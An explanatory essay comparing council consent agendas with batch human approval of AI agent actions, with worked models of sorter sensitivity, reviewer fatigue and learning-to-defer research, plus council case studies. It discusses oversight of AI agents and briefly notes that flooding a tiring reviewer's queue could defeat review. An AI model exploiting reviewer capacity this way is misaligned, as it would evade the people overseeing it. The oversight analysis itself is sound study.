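# Consent agendas and the batch approval of AI outputs

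## How a consent agenda works and how AI outputs could be approved the same way

A consent agenda, also called a consent calendar, is a list of items that a council, board or legislature treats as routine and adopts together in one vote. City councils use it for the minutes of the last meeting, payroll, permits and standard contracts, so members can spend the meeting on matters that need debate. If a member objects to an item, it is "pulled" from the list, and the body discusses and decides it separately.

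Companies that use AI agents have a similar problem of volume. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks with software tools, and it can propose more actions than its owner has time to check one by one. Some software vendors now recommend batch approval, in which a person approves many AI outputs or actions at once. Residents question whether a council's consent agenda hides the items that most need scrutiny or frees attention for them, and the same question applies to batch approval.

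### The procedure

A body must first authorize the use of a consent agenda. *Using a Consent Agenda*, by the parliamentarian Colette Collier Trohan, describes a special rule of order that a board adopts for this purpose. The steps after that vary little. The outline here follows *Understanding the Consent Agenda in Local Government Meetings*, a guide from MRSC, a nonprofit that serves local governments in Washington State.

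Staff first propose items, such as a road contract, a permit or a transfer between budget lines. Whoever prepares the agenda, normally the clerk, the administrator or the chair, then decides which items are routine. This decision is the sorting step, and the official, committee, rule or AI model that makes it is the sorter. The routine items go into the agenda as a numbered list, which members receive with the supporting papers well before the meeting. MRSC recommends publishing everything at least a week ahead.

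At the meeting, the chair goes through the list and asks whether anyone wants an item removed. A member may want an item removed to debate it, ask a question about it or vote against it. The members then adopt everything still on the list in one vote and take up the removed items immediately or later in the meeting. In Pierce County, Washington, the clerk announces where on the regular agenda a removed item will appear, and the public may comment before the consent vote. The minutes should record that the consent agenda passed unanimously and name the removed items.

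A body can group routine items on a list without approving them all in a single vote. The US House of Representatives had a Consent Calendar from 1909, and the clerk called the bills on it one by one. Members gradually turned to other procedures, and the House replaced the calendar in 1995 (Oleszek, 2003, *The House's Corrections Calendar*). The California Assembly does vote once on a group of bills, after a review of both party caucuses' recommendations, a practice known there as "batching" (Micheli, 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions About Legislative Measures on Consent*).

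### Why silence counts as agreement

The justification for the single vote comes from a general principle of parliamentary rules that Henry Robert set out in the 1915 revision of his *Rules of Order*, available from Project Gutenberg. Rules of procedure exist to protect the minority, so an assembly with no minority to protect can do without most of them. The chair may therefore assume general consent on routine business until somebody objects, and a single objection is enough to require a regular vote. Robert also described a procedure similar to the consent agenda. When a committee reports amendments that call for no debate, the chair holds one vote on all of them, except those for which a member has asked for a separate vote.

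He cautioned that silence does not show that every member is in favour, since an opponent who knows that resistance is useless may go along. He also held that an assembly cannot waive rules that protect absent members, such as one requiring advance notice of an amendment to the by-laws, even by a unanimous vote, because the absentees have not consented. It seems to follow that a lack of objections means something only when the people with a reason to object were there and knew what was on the list.

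### Getting onto the list

Bodies differ in how they establish that nobody is likely to object to an item. Some leave the decision to one official. Under the city code of Kimberly, Idaho, for example, the mayor determines which items are routine and noncontroversial. Others require an earlier vote as evidence. In 2020 the City of Oakland defined a consent item as one that a committee had recommended unanimously and that the council's Rules Committee considered neither controversial nor of high public interest.

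Oakland later loosened the definition. The newer wording, on the agenda for the City of Oakland's *Concurrent Meeting of the Oakland Redevelopment Successor Agency and the City Council* (2025), requires unanimity only among the committee members present. It also lets the Rules and Legislation Committee put an item on the list directly, without a unanimous recommendation. Items that attract high public interest or controversy, or that need a public hearing, still stay off the list.

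California's test for bills is stricter. Joint Rule 22.1 is part of the California Legislature's *SCR1*, the resolution that sets common rules for the two houses in 2025 and 2026. Under it, a committee may recommend a bill for the consent calendar only if

- every committee member present voted for it, with a quorum in the room;
- nobody at the committee meeting spoke against the final version;
- the bill's author asked for the placement before the committee's final action.

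Members cannot pass the bill until the second legislative day after its placement. If anyone amends it on the floor, it loses its consent status, presumably because the committee did not agree to the amended text.

All of these test for disagreement, which is an imperfect sign of harm. A committee can unanimously approve a contract with a misplaced decimal point if nobody notices it. Restricting which kinds of items are eligible catches some of the problems that a disagreement test misses. The US House had "official objectors", members whom the party leaders appointed to screen the Consent Calendar. According to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Deschler's Precedents*, they announced in 1969 that generally no bill costing more than $1 million should pass that way, and that no bill changing national or international policy should pass that way either. MRSC would also keep audit reports,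 annual budgets and major policy decisions off the list, even if nobody objects to them.

### Getting off the list

In many bodies, a single member can pull an item from the consent agenda. *The role of the consent agenda* (2026), an editorial in Nebraska's McCook Gazette, explains that usually the member needs no second, vote or reason, and the chair cannot refuse. Any member of the California Legislature can likewise return a bill to the ordinary file by objecting. The Minnesota Legislature requires objections from three senators or at least five members of the House. The senators must also object on the ground that the bill is controversial, according to the Minnesota Senate's *Explanation of Consent Calendar*.

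Members of the public have a weaker claim to have an item removed. Under the city code of Indio, California, the mayor asks the council, the staff and the audience whether anyone wants an item removed, and then "may" move it to the regular agenda. The City of San Jose also accepts requests from the public, but it too says "may" and doesn't promise to remove the item.

Berkeley, California, deliberately made it harder to remove items from its consent calendar. One council member or four public speakers could once move an item off the calendar for debate, but the council raised the threshold to three council members. In *Reforms to Public Comment Procedures at meetings of the Berkeley City Council*, Rigel Robinson (2023), a council member, credited the change with smoother meetings and less obstruction of items that had broad support, but gave no figures to support this impression. The change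 also means that a member who notices a problem with an item must persuade two colleagues before the council will discuss it.

The City of Berkeley's *City Council Rules of Procedure and Order Revisions* (2024) is a 101-page file that staff submitted as an item on the consent calendar. Under the revised rules it proposes, a council member can have a "no" or an abstention recorded on a single consent item. Moving an item from debate onto the consent calendar takes the agreement of the entire council.

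### Forty changes to a company's records

Suppose a company has an AI agent clean up its customer and supplier records. Overnight, the agent proposes 40 changes. Most fix a spelling or a phone number, several merge duplicate entries, two delete old accounts, and one replaces the bank account to which the company sends a supplier's payments. No change takes effect until an employee approves it.

The agent here does the work of the staff who draft items for a council. The sorter could be another model or a fixed rule, such as one that treats changes to phone numbers as routine but not changes to bank details. The employee is the approver, the person or body whose approval puts the items into effect. Suppose the sorter sets 4 changes aside and lists the other 36 as routine. The employee reads the list, pulls one change that looks odd, and approves the remaining 35 with one click. The employee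 then decides separately on the pulled change and the 4 that were set aside.

Suppose 2 of the 40 changes are harmful: the new bank account, which a fraudster supplied, and a merge of two customers who share a name. Prevalence is the share of harmful items among all the items a person checks, so here it is 5 percent. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the sorter marks for separate review. If the sorter sets aside the bank account but lists the merge as routine, its sensitivity is 50 percent. The employee can still catch the merge by noticing it among the 36. If the employee misses it, the company's best chance of catching it is an audit sample, which is a few items that someone draws at random from the approved batch and checks in full.

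Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends the sorting half of this arrangement. It advises first classifying an agent's actions into three tiers of risk, then pausing the agent for the high-risk ones. People who must review every action end up approving them without examining them, but without any review the agent's autonomy has no limit.

*Why your AI agents need human approval gates*, by the automation software company Activepieces, covers the bundling half of the process. In its example, an agent makes 50 similar requests a day. The company would put them on one screen with bulk actions so that the approver can handle them in one sitting of about 15 minutes, or about 18 seconds per request.

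A consent agenda passes any item that nobody mentions, but a system can also do the reverse and drop any item that nobody picks. In WorkOS's *Curating queues beats approving actions* (2026), a blogger describes an agent that proposes eight post topics at a time. The blogger keeps the good ones and lets the others lapse. Picking suits work where a person wants only a few of the candidates. If 38 of 40 record changes are correct, picking the good ones would take about as long as approving them one by one.

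### Where the two settings differ

The employee decides alone, while a council has several members who often want different things. The House built these differences into its procedure. The leaders of both parties generally appointed three objectors each, and these six studied the bills beforehand. One objection delayed a bill until the next call of the calendar, and three struck it off. A Republican objector had good reason to examine closely a bill that Democrats wanted to pass quickly. Nobody opposes the employee in this way, and the employee may mostly want to finish the list.

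Batch approval of AI outputs also lacks public notice. A resident who reads a council's agenda can ask a member to pull an item, but the supplier whose bank details are about to change is not told. The supplier is therefore like an absent member, whose protection cannot be waived by any vote.

The model that sorts the items may also have written them. In California, a committee votes on a bill after it is drafted and before it goes on the calendar. If one model both proposes changes and labels them routine, a single misunderstanding can cause errors in both steps. For example, an agent that mistakes two customers for the same person has no reason to flag merging their records as risky.

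The volume of work also differs. Berkeley's council must hold at least 24 meetings a year, while an agent can produce another 40 changes before the employee has finished reviewing the first 40. Legislators can also slow the process when they have too much to read. The House objectors for private bills, for example, cited the large number of bills and agreed to consider only those that had been on the calendar for seven days.

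Last, approving an AI output can have immediate effects. A California bill that passes one house on consent still has to pass the other house and reach the governor. A new bank account can become active as soon as someone clicks to approve it, and the next payment goes to that account. This matters less for some items, such as a misspelled name, which anyone can correct. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for software developers, names payments, deletions and messages to outsiders as the operations that need human oversight.

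### Three meanings of "hides"

People who complain that a bundle hides things may mean that the approver never saw an item. *The Decision Packet* (2026) describes a working tool for answering agents' questions in batches. Its "Take all remaining" button accepts the recommendation on every undecided row that has one, including rows hidden by a filter. Someone who filters for routine items and presses the button will also approve the exceptions. Council members can also miss items on a paper agenda. MRSC counts vague descriptions and overlong lists among the common mistakes because they make it hard for members to spot items that need individual attention.

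They can also mean that the approver saw the item but did not examine it. Council members sometimes arrive without having read the papers. With AI outputs, researchers worry about approval fatigue, in which people check less carefully after many requests for approval, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking. To answer this complaint, one would have to know whether the approver would have caught a bad item, not just that the item was on the screen.

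Or they can mean that no record shows how anyone judged the item. MRSC warns that minutes without details make it hard to prove later that a council approved a particular thing. Software can log everything with almost no effort, and AWS recommends recording each human decision with its time and the reviewer's identity. Such a log would show who approved the batch of 35 changes and when, but not whether that person thought about change number 27.

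### The case for bundling and the case against it

Defenders of the consent agenda say that the real work on routine items happens before the meeting. David Lim, a council member in San Mateo, California, made this argument in about 2011. Lim conceded that most items on a council's agenda were on the consent calendar and passed in less time than it took to type a paragraph about them, but said that staff had spent days, weeks or months on each one. Lim also reported reading every staff report and its attachments, looking up each contractor and its licences, and questioning staff where necessary before agreeing to leave an item on the list. If members prepare like that, a public debate on root control in the sewers adds little and takes time from contested items. However, Lim's account covers only one member's preparation. The McCook editorial writer, who has been in the news business for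 30 years, offers some outside support, having found no "bombshells" in the consent agendas of the bodies the paper covers. This is weak evidence, since reporters are unlikely to hear about items that nobody discusses.

However, a single vote looks the same whether or not anyone did the preparation. The same editorial writer says that boards less inclined to debate in public tend to have fuller consent agendas and pull fewer items, so a low number of removals can mean either good sorting or a passive board. The objection is stronger for AI outputs, because Lim's preparatory stage does not exist unless the company creates it. The agent drafted the 40 changes overnight, without weeks of expert work, and the employee's first look at the list may be the only review they get. Once the sorter has labelled the mistaken merge as routine, the employee will probably give it less attention than if the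 list were unsorted. The company benefits only if the employee uses the time saved to catch more harm among the changes that the sorter set aside.

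## A worked model of what bundling catches and misses

This example uses invented numbers to show how accurate a sorter must be for bundling to be worthwhile. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are harmful. A sorter marks 8 of the harmful outputs and 99 harmless ones for separate review. The other 893 outputs, including 2 harmful ones, go into the bundle.

The approver reads the 107 marked outputs carefully and catches 90 percent of the harmful ones. The approver only skims the bundle and catches 5 percent of the harmful outputs in it. Suppose also that without a sorter the same person would check all 1,000 outputs, grow tired, and catch half of the harmful ones.

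| | Outputs | Harmful | Share caught | Harmful outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate review | 107 | 8 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Bundle | 893 | 2 | 5% | 1.9 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 10 | 73% | 2.7 |
| Tired approver, no sorting | 1,000 | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |

The fractional counts are averages over many such batches. Of the 2.7 bad items the approver misses, 1.9, or about 70 percent, are in the bundle. But bundling also cuts the total missed almost in half, from 5 to 2.7. Anyone who investigates failures afterwards will therefore find most of them in the bundle even when bundling works well, so a collection of bad items that passed in bundles is not enough to show that bundling did damage.

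The gain comes from directing the approver's attention to the marked outputs, of which about 1 in 13 is harmful, compared with 1 in 100 overall and roughly 1 in 450 in the bundle. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, calculated a similar gain from medical data. Doctors who graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease made errors on about 5.5 percent of them, and an algorithm on about 4 percent. The error rate fell to about 3.5 percent when the algorithm graded only some of the photographs and the doctors' effort was spread over the rest. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40 percent of the photographs, so having doctors grade those added nothing.

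That calculation recombined grades that doctors had already given independently, so it supports the claim that freed effort can be useful, but not that a busy employee will spend it on the difficult cases.

### How good the sorter has to be

Let s be the sorter's sensitivity, which is 0.8 in the example. The approver catches 90 percent of the harmful outputs that the sorter marks and 5 percent of those it doesn't, so the total share caught is

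0.90s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.05 + 0.85s.

A tired person who checks everything catches half of the 10 harmful outputs. Bundling catches as many when the sorter's sensitivity, s, is 0.45 / 0.85, or about 0.53, and fewer when sensitivity is lower. If the sorter marks 6 of the harmful outputs, the approver misses 4.4, and if it marks 5, the approver misses 5.25.

More generally, let r be the share caught in separate review, b the share caught in the bundle, and u the share caught when the approver checks everything unsorted. As long as r is larger than b, the break-even sensitivity is

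(u − b) / (r − b).

The number of harmful outputs cancels out, so a company can work out the threshold without knowing how common harm is, but it does need to know how well its approver would do without bundling. If the approver would catch 70 percent of the harmful outputs in the full list, the sorter needs a sensitivity of at least 76 percent. If the approver would catch 85 percent, the sorter needs at least 94 percent. Bundling is therefore hard to justify for short lists, because an employee with only 40 record changes to approve can probably check them all with reasonable care.

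False alarms don't appear in the formula, but they affect r because every harmless output the sorter marks lengthens the separate pile. If the sorter marked 30 percent of the harmless outputs instead of 10, the approver would have 305 to read. At a sensitivity of 80 percent, r could fall from 90 percent to about 61 percent before bundling lost its advantage.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the related point that even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers when nearly all actions are harmless. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with a simulation in which an alert model flagged suspicious bank account applications for analysts. The simulation used a million synthetic applications, 1.1 percent of them fraudulent. About 11 percent of the alerts were real fraud when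 the model was set to flag 5 percent of honest applications, but only about 6 percent were when it was set to flag 15 percent.

An agent's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation called READY, in which the accuracy of two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, one system needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work, and the other needed 29.6 percent reviewed. Presumably the second system's errors were easier to pick out.

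The example also treats every harmful output as equally bad. If each of the 2 harmful outputs in the bundle does k times as much damage as each of the other 8, the expected damage with bundling is 1.9k + 0.8. With the tired approver, who misses half of each kind, it is k + 4. Bundling is worse when k exceeds about 3.6, even though it misses fewer harmful outputs. k could easily be that high if a company's sorter caught misspelled addresses but overlooked changed bank details.

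### When the harmful items look routine

The sorter's sensitivity depends on the kind of harm. A sorter that looks for unusual features may mark an invoice for ten times the normal amount but not a fraudulent invoice copied from a genuine one. Suppose all 10 harmful outputs look so ordinary that the sorter marks only 2 of them. The approver then misses 0.2 in separate review and 7.6 in the bundle, for a total of 7.8, compared with 5 when checking everything. If the sorter marks harmful outputs no more often than harmless ones, the approver misses about 8.7.

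This comparison may be unfair to bundling, since a tired approver would also overlook many harmful outputs that look ordinary. If the approver caught only 20 percent of them in the full list, 8 would get through, and bundling would again be slightly better. The damage from a poor sorter therefore depends on whether the approver has information that the sorter lacks. An employee who remembers that a supplier never changes banks could catch the false invoice, but only by reading it. If neither the approver nor the sorter can recognize the harm, the arrangement of the list makes little difference.

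The company may not notice that its sorter is failing. In the original example, the approver catches 7.2 harmful outputs in separate review and 0.1 in the bundle. From these catches alone, the company would conclude that the sorter marks 99 percent of harmful outputs, when it actually marks 80 percent. With the ordinary-looking outputs, the approver catches 1.8 in separate review and 0.4 in the bundle, so the sorter appears to mark 82 percent when it actually marks 20 percent. The company would discover the difference only if it heard about the damage later or audited a sample from the bundle.

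Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model this problem mathematically on a social platform. An algorithm decides which posts to keep, which to remove and which to put in a queue for human reviewers. It learns the truth about a post only if a person reviews it. The algorithm therefore sends some posts to reviewers mainly for the information, but allows only one such post in the queue at a time so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' time.

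They also argue against a common rule, which is to fill the queue with posts whose estimated harm is borderline. A reviewer's time may do more good on a type of post that looks safe on average but varies a lot than on a borderline type whose posts are all much alike. For record changes, this would mean that "supplier updates" could deserve separate review even if nearly all of them are harmless, because the rare bad one does so much damage.

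### Seven approvers instead of one

Suppose a council has seven members and each has a 20 percent chance of noticing a given problem on the consent agenda. If they notice problems independently, the chance that all seven miss it is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21 percent, so the council catches it about 79 percent of the time. An employee with the same ability who approves an AI agent's changes alone catches a given problem 20 percent of the time.

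The 79 percent figure holds if a single member can pull an item. If it takes three members, as in Berkeley, the chance that at least three of the seven notice the problem independently is only 15 percent, lower than for one person acting alone. A member who notices something can try to persuade two others, so the real chance that the item is pulled should lie between 15 and 79 percent.

Independence is a strong assumption when all the members read the same staff report. Suppose the report leaves out the decisive fact for half of all problems, so no member can notice them, and each member notices 40 percent of the rest. Each member still notices 20 percent of all problems, but the seven together now catch only 49 percent. If all seven noticed exactly the same problems, together they would catch 20 percent, the same as one member alone.

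Software engineers have studied the same question, because running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote only works well if the versions fail on different inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a well-known 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of human programmers. The researchers gave the agents the same specification for a missile-launch decision program, then ran a million random inputs through each of the 48 programs that passed a screening test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

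Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. A company that adds more AI reviewers can therefore expect some benefit, but less than the multiplication would give.

A second check can also add nothing because it shares the first one's source of error. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes software for a satellite catalogue that had two verification paths, both of which used the same definitions for the satellites' status codes. Whenever a definition was wrong, both paths gave the same wrong answer. Someone found the errors only by going back to the catalogue's own documentation. Three people who approve 40 changes from the same AI-written summary have the same problem.

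Approvers can also lose independence by relying on one another. Each of the seven members may pay less attention because six others have presumably read the papers, which psychologists call social loafing. If each member's chance of noticing a problem falls from 20 percent to 5, the council catches it 30 percent of the time. If it falls to about 3 percent, the seven members together do no better than one attentive person.

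The evidence on whether it happens is mixed. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for rare targets, either alone or in pairs who inspected the same images in turn. Single inspectors found 40 percent of the targets. Pairs in which the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks found 71 percent, slightly more than they would if the two inspectors' misses were independent. In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a reliable partner, and they spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. Pairs still found more targets than individuals did.

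Cymek also cites an earlier study in which two people monitoring a simulated chemical plant together did no more cross-checking than one person alone. Council members are probably more like the inspectors who saw their partners' marks, since each can see that nobody else has pulled an item.

### A reviewer who tires with every request

In the example so far, the tired approver has a fixed catch rate of 50 percent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) instead models a reviewer whose reliability depends on how many requests have already arrived. The study used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, chosen mostly because they were hard to judge. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The system automatically approved actions that scored below a chosen threshold and sent the rest to a simulated human reviewer. Automatically approving actions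 is like bundling them for an approver who catches nothing.

The reviewer's reliability r after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20 percent, where it stays. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 60 percent at the 45th request and reaches 20 percent at the 65th.

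Turan tried different thresholds for three capacities and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the system allowed them or because the reviewer missed them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at the best share | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
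| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the reviewer was worse than sending about two-thirds or three-quarters. In the same model, someone could also exploit the reviewer's limited capacity by flooding the queue. The result follows almost directly from the formula, as Turan acknowledges. The model assumes the fatigue, and no human reviewer took part. If the simulated reviewer never tired, sending everything would be the safest policy, because the risk scores were poor at separating dangerous actions from safe ones. The simulation shows that more review can reduce safety if people tire in roughly this way, but not whether they do.

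The table's percentages don't apply to ordinary batches either. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions (66 percent) as dangerous, so the system had few safe actions to keep away from the reviewer. Fifty-two of the 83 merely needed a person's approval, such as discarding work the agent had not yet uploaded, and a reviewer might have good reason to approve some of those.

The formula can also replace the fixed catch rates for careful and tired review in the example of 1,000 outputs. With a capacity of 25 and harmful outputs spread evenly through the list, a reviewer who checks everything catches 24 percent of the harmful outputs. A reviewer who checks only the 107 marked outputs catches 53 percent of the harmful ones among them, far below the 90 percent assumed earlier, because 107 is more than four times the capacity. If the approver still catches 5 percent of the harmful outputs in the bundle,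 bundling misses 5.6 harmful outputs and checking everything misses 7.6. The break-even sensitivity falls to about 38 percent. Faster fatigue therefore makes both arrangements less safe but strengthens the case for sorting.

All of these calculations assume that people agree on which items are harmful. Turan tested this by having three AI personas (one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance) label the same 125 actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. Turan counted dangerous actions using one author's own judgments, which matched the personas' majority view 74 percent of the time.

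AI personas are a weak substitute for human raters, so the 0.52 figure is little evidence of how far real reviewers would agree. But it does illustrate a difficulty for any company checking whether its sorter is above the break-even. The sorter might have a sensitivity of 80 percent by the cautious employee's standards and a quite different sensitivity by the pragmatic employee's.

### Models that learn when to ask a person

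Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from research on "learning to defer", in which an AI system learns which cases to decide and which to hand to a person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, called FALCON. Each case it hands over adds one unit to the person's workload. The simulated person improves during a short warm-up and then gets worse, slowly at first and then more steeply. The system learns a policy that keeps the person's share of the cases within set limits. On four image datasets, dividing the work was more accurate than leaving it all to the AI or all to the person.

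The setup makes that result likely. On one collection, the AI alone was right 65 percent of the time. The simulated person's accuracy started at 70 to 90 percent, peaked at 80 to 100 percent and eventually fell to 40 to 50 percent. Since the person is better than the AI when fresh and worse when tired, a policy that uses the person early and sparingly should do best.

Alves and colleagues instead modeled limited attention as a fixed limit on the number of cases each of their nine simulated fraud analysts could handle. The analysts didn't tire. Their system, DeCCaF, estimated how likely each analyst was to be right about each alert, then assigned the whole batch to reduce the total cost of errors. This cut the cost by an average of 8.4 percent compared with the alternatives they tested. But the analysts saw only the applications that the alert model had flagged, not the fraudulent ones it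 had passed. In the earlier example, better assignment could therefore reduce the 0.8 harmful outputs missed in separate review, but not the 1.9 in the bundle.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, let the system adjust to the person's recent record of right and wrong answers. They based simulated experts on three real people whose accuracy had changed while they labelled images. Their system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time, and the gain was largest for a person whose accuracy dropped sharply after about 30 of 50 images. Most of the gain came from using the person's usual pattern. Withholding all feedback on the person's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

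Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern, and the system received it only on cases it had handed over. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that has stopped handing cases to a tired expert cannot detect when the expert has recovered, and they suggest that it hand over an occasional case to check.

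## How councils use consent agendas in practice

Councils pass most of their business on consent. In 2012 the board of supervisors of San Joaquin County, California, took up 664 items in public, and 606 of them (91 percent) were consent items, according to *County Board of Supervisor's Agendas*, a 2013 report by the county's grand jury. The grand jury, a panel of residents that examines local government, had noticed that the supervisors seemed to discuss fewer items than nearby city councils did, so it reviewed a year of the board's agendas and then a year of agendas from two neighbouring counties.

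| County, 2012 | Meetings | Consent items | Discussion items | Public hearings | Share on consent | Meetings with no discussion item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Joaquin | 31 | 606 | 35 | 23 | 91% | 12 |
| Sacramento | 23 | 927 | 86 | 84 | 85% | 0 |
| Stanislaus | 36 | 499 | 58 | 23 | 86% | 10 |

The jurors wrote that 11 San Joaquin meetings had no discussion item, but their table shows 12. Five of those 12 also had no public hearing, so the consent list was the only business the jurors counted at those meetings.

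The jurors offered three explanations for the high share of items on consent. Some of those items may belong in open discussion, the county's business may be mostly routine, or the supervisors may be leaving issues off the agenda that they ought to discuss. The jurors couldn't say which was right, and they accepted that the board had followed the law. They found that neither the law nor the board's own rules determined which items should go on consent. Department heads suggested where to place each item, and a committee of the board's chair, the county administrator, the county's lawyer and the clerk decided.

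The 91 percent figure looks high but not strange compared with the neighbouring counties. Sacramento's supervisors had much longer lists, averaging 40 items and reaching 75 at one meeting in May, yet they had something to discuss at every meeting.

The jurors also looked at how a resident could have an item pulled. Anyone could ask, and the chair decided whether to pull it. The chair explained this aloud early in each meeting, but neither the agendas nor the county website mentioned it, so residents learned how to object only once they were at the meeting. Stanislaus County printed instructions on every agenda, and the jurors recommended that San Joaquin do the same by the end of September 2013.

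### What a unanimous vote can mean

Votes against an item are rare. Hamlet, a company that uses AI to monitor council minutes, analyzed 8.1 million records from 142 larger US cities and counties over 17 years. Bridge Michigan reported that only 1.59 percent of agenda items drew a dissenting vote. In Ann Arbor, Michigan, the share was 18.19 percent, three times the share in Pima County, Arizona, which ranked second.

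Sunil Rajaraman, Hamlet's founder, takes the low figure to mean that most councils are rubber-stamping and that the real discussions happen elsewhere. That may be true of many councils, but the figure doesn't establish it. Part of the low rate is arithmetic. Suppose a council puts 90 percent of its items on consent and nobody votes against any of them. If 1.59 percent of all its items draw a dissenting vote, then about 16 percent of the items it takes up separately do, which is close to Ann Arbor's overall rate. (This assumes that Hamlet counted each consent item separately.)

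A unanimous vote on a consent agenda shows only that staff correctly predicted which items nobody would oppose. The vote looks the same whether or not the members read the papers. An observer would need to see the questions members sent to staff beforehand, or check some of the adopted items in full, to tell a careful council from a passive one.

Frequent dissent doesn't prove careful reading either, because a member can vote with a bloc without having read the papers. Ann Arbor hasn't elected a Republican to its council since 2003, and Hamlet's study describes progressive members forming blocs on particular issues.

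The time a council spends on an item is a better measure of scrutiny than the vote. *Dallas / City Council*, a website built on the city's voting records and meeting videos from 2024 to 2026, measures both. The Dallas council adopts about four-fifths of its items on consent, and debate on the remaining fifth takes up about half of its time in the chamber. Items with four or more votes against them took about ten times as long as unanimous ones. This fits the claim that bundling items leaves time for disputes, although the site covers no period without a consent agenda for comparison.

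Most of the debating time in Dallas still went to items that passed with little or no opposition, because unanimous items outnumbered contested ones 37 to 1. Residents, who may speak for three minutes each, used some of that time. A council can therefore examine an item at length and then adopt it unanimously, so the number of dissenting votes doesn't show how much scrutiny items received. Even with a consent agenda, Dallas's meetings ran longer than those of Houston, Austin, Fort Worth and El Paso.

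### Camera contracts on the consent list

In some councils, pulling an item is ordinary. On August 12, 2025, the council of Sedona, Arizona, had nine consent items. The mayor pulled one for public comment, a council member pulled another, and the council adopted the other seven by 6–0, according to the City of Sedona's *Action Item List* (2025). However, Robert Wechsler, a retired research director, writes in City Ethics' *Misuse of Consent Agendas* that members rarely pull items and often have little idea what is on the list, but he gives no count.

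Several councils have put similar purchases of licence-plate cameras on their consent agendas, so their decisions can be compared. The vendor in the four cases here is Flock, whose cameras photograph passing cars so that police can search for a vehicle later. Critics usually object that other agencies, especially federal immigration officers, might get access to the data.

On May 1, 2023, the town council of Flower Mound, Texas, had an agreement with Flock on its consent agenda for cameras at five locations, which the police wanted to try for 60 days without obligation. At the meeting, someone asked to move the agreement to the regular agenda. Council members then raised questions about privacy, security and how long the police would keep the images. They postponed the decision to learn more about the town's own policy for the cameras, Community Impact reported.

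In March 2025, city staff in Brentwood, California, put a two-year, $240,000 contract for 32 license plate readers and three surveillance cameras on the consent agenda. Council member Jovita Mendoza objected that it was "inappropriate to sneak it into consent", according to Contra Costa News' *Brentwood Agrees to Add 32 Flock License Plate Reader Cameras*. The police chief, Tim Herbert, replied that the contract expanded an existing program with a different company, so it hadn't seemed likely to be a big issue. Mendoza answered that the new system was more intrusive. The council approved the contract 5–0, with Mendoza voting in favour.

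Both had a point. Brentwood had used plate readers for years, and 19 of the 32 new ones replaced old units. But the new cameras could also search for a car by its colour, make or bumper stickers, and they would cover nearly every road out of the city. Sorting contracts by whether the city has bought something similar before would class this one as routine. An AI sorter that treats changes to existing records as safer than new records could make the same mistake.

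Palm Springs, California, put a $280,000 purchase of Flock's crime-analysis software on its consent agenda, then pulled it so that the police chief could answer questions. Naomi Soto, the mayor pro tem, pointed to a clause that gave Flock a licence to use the city's data and seemed to go beyond the city's privacy policy. The council unanimously approved the purchase but asked for clearer wording (The Palm Springs Post, *After assurances from city's police chief, council approves agreement*).

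In February 2026, the city council of Marshalltown, Iowa, pulled a $190,000 Flock contract renewal from its consent agenda and heard from several residents. One of them, Layne Pieri, cited Mountain View, California, where someone had turned on a nationwide search setting without the police department's knowledge. The council then approved the contract unchanged by a vote of 6–1, according to the Times-Republican's *Council authorizes Flock contract after pulling item from consent agenda*.

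Debate therefore delayed one of the four contracts and prompted a correction to another. The other three votes to approve drew only one vote against, in Marshalltown, where the contract passed unchanged. The Palm Springs vote was unanimous, even though a member had found a real problem with the wording. Judging these debates by the number of dissenting votes would rank the Marshalltown debate above the more useful one in Palm Springs.

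A council can get more from debating an item if it treats the item as contentious from the start. In November 2026, while dozens of people protested, Sacramento's city council renewed a $17.7 million contract with Axon, which supplies its police with body cameras and AI-assisted software. Wu (2026) reports in *Sacramento's Axon contract buys body cams, AI analysis and more* that the council attached conditions: the city must own all the data, Axon may not use it to train AI, and the contract returns to the council if Axon refuses the terms.

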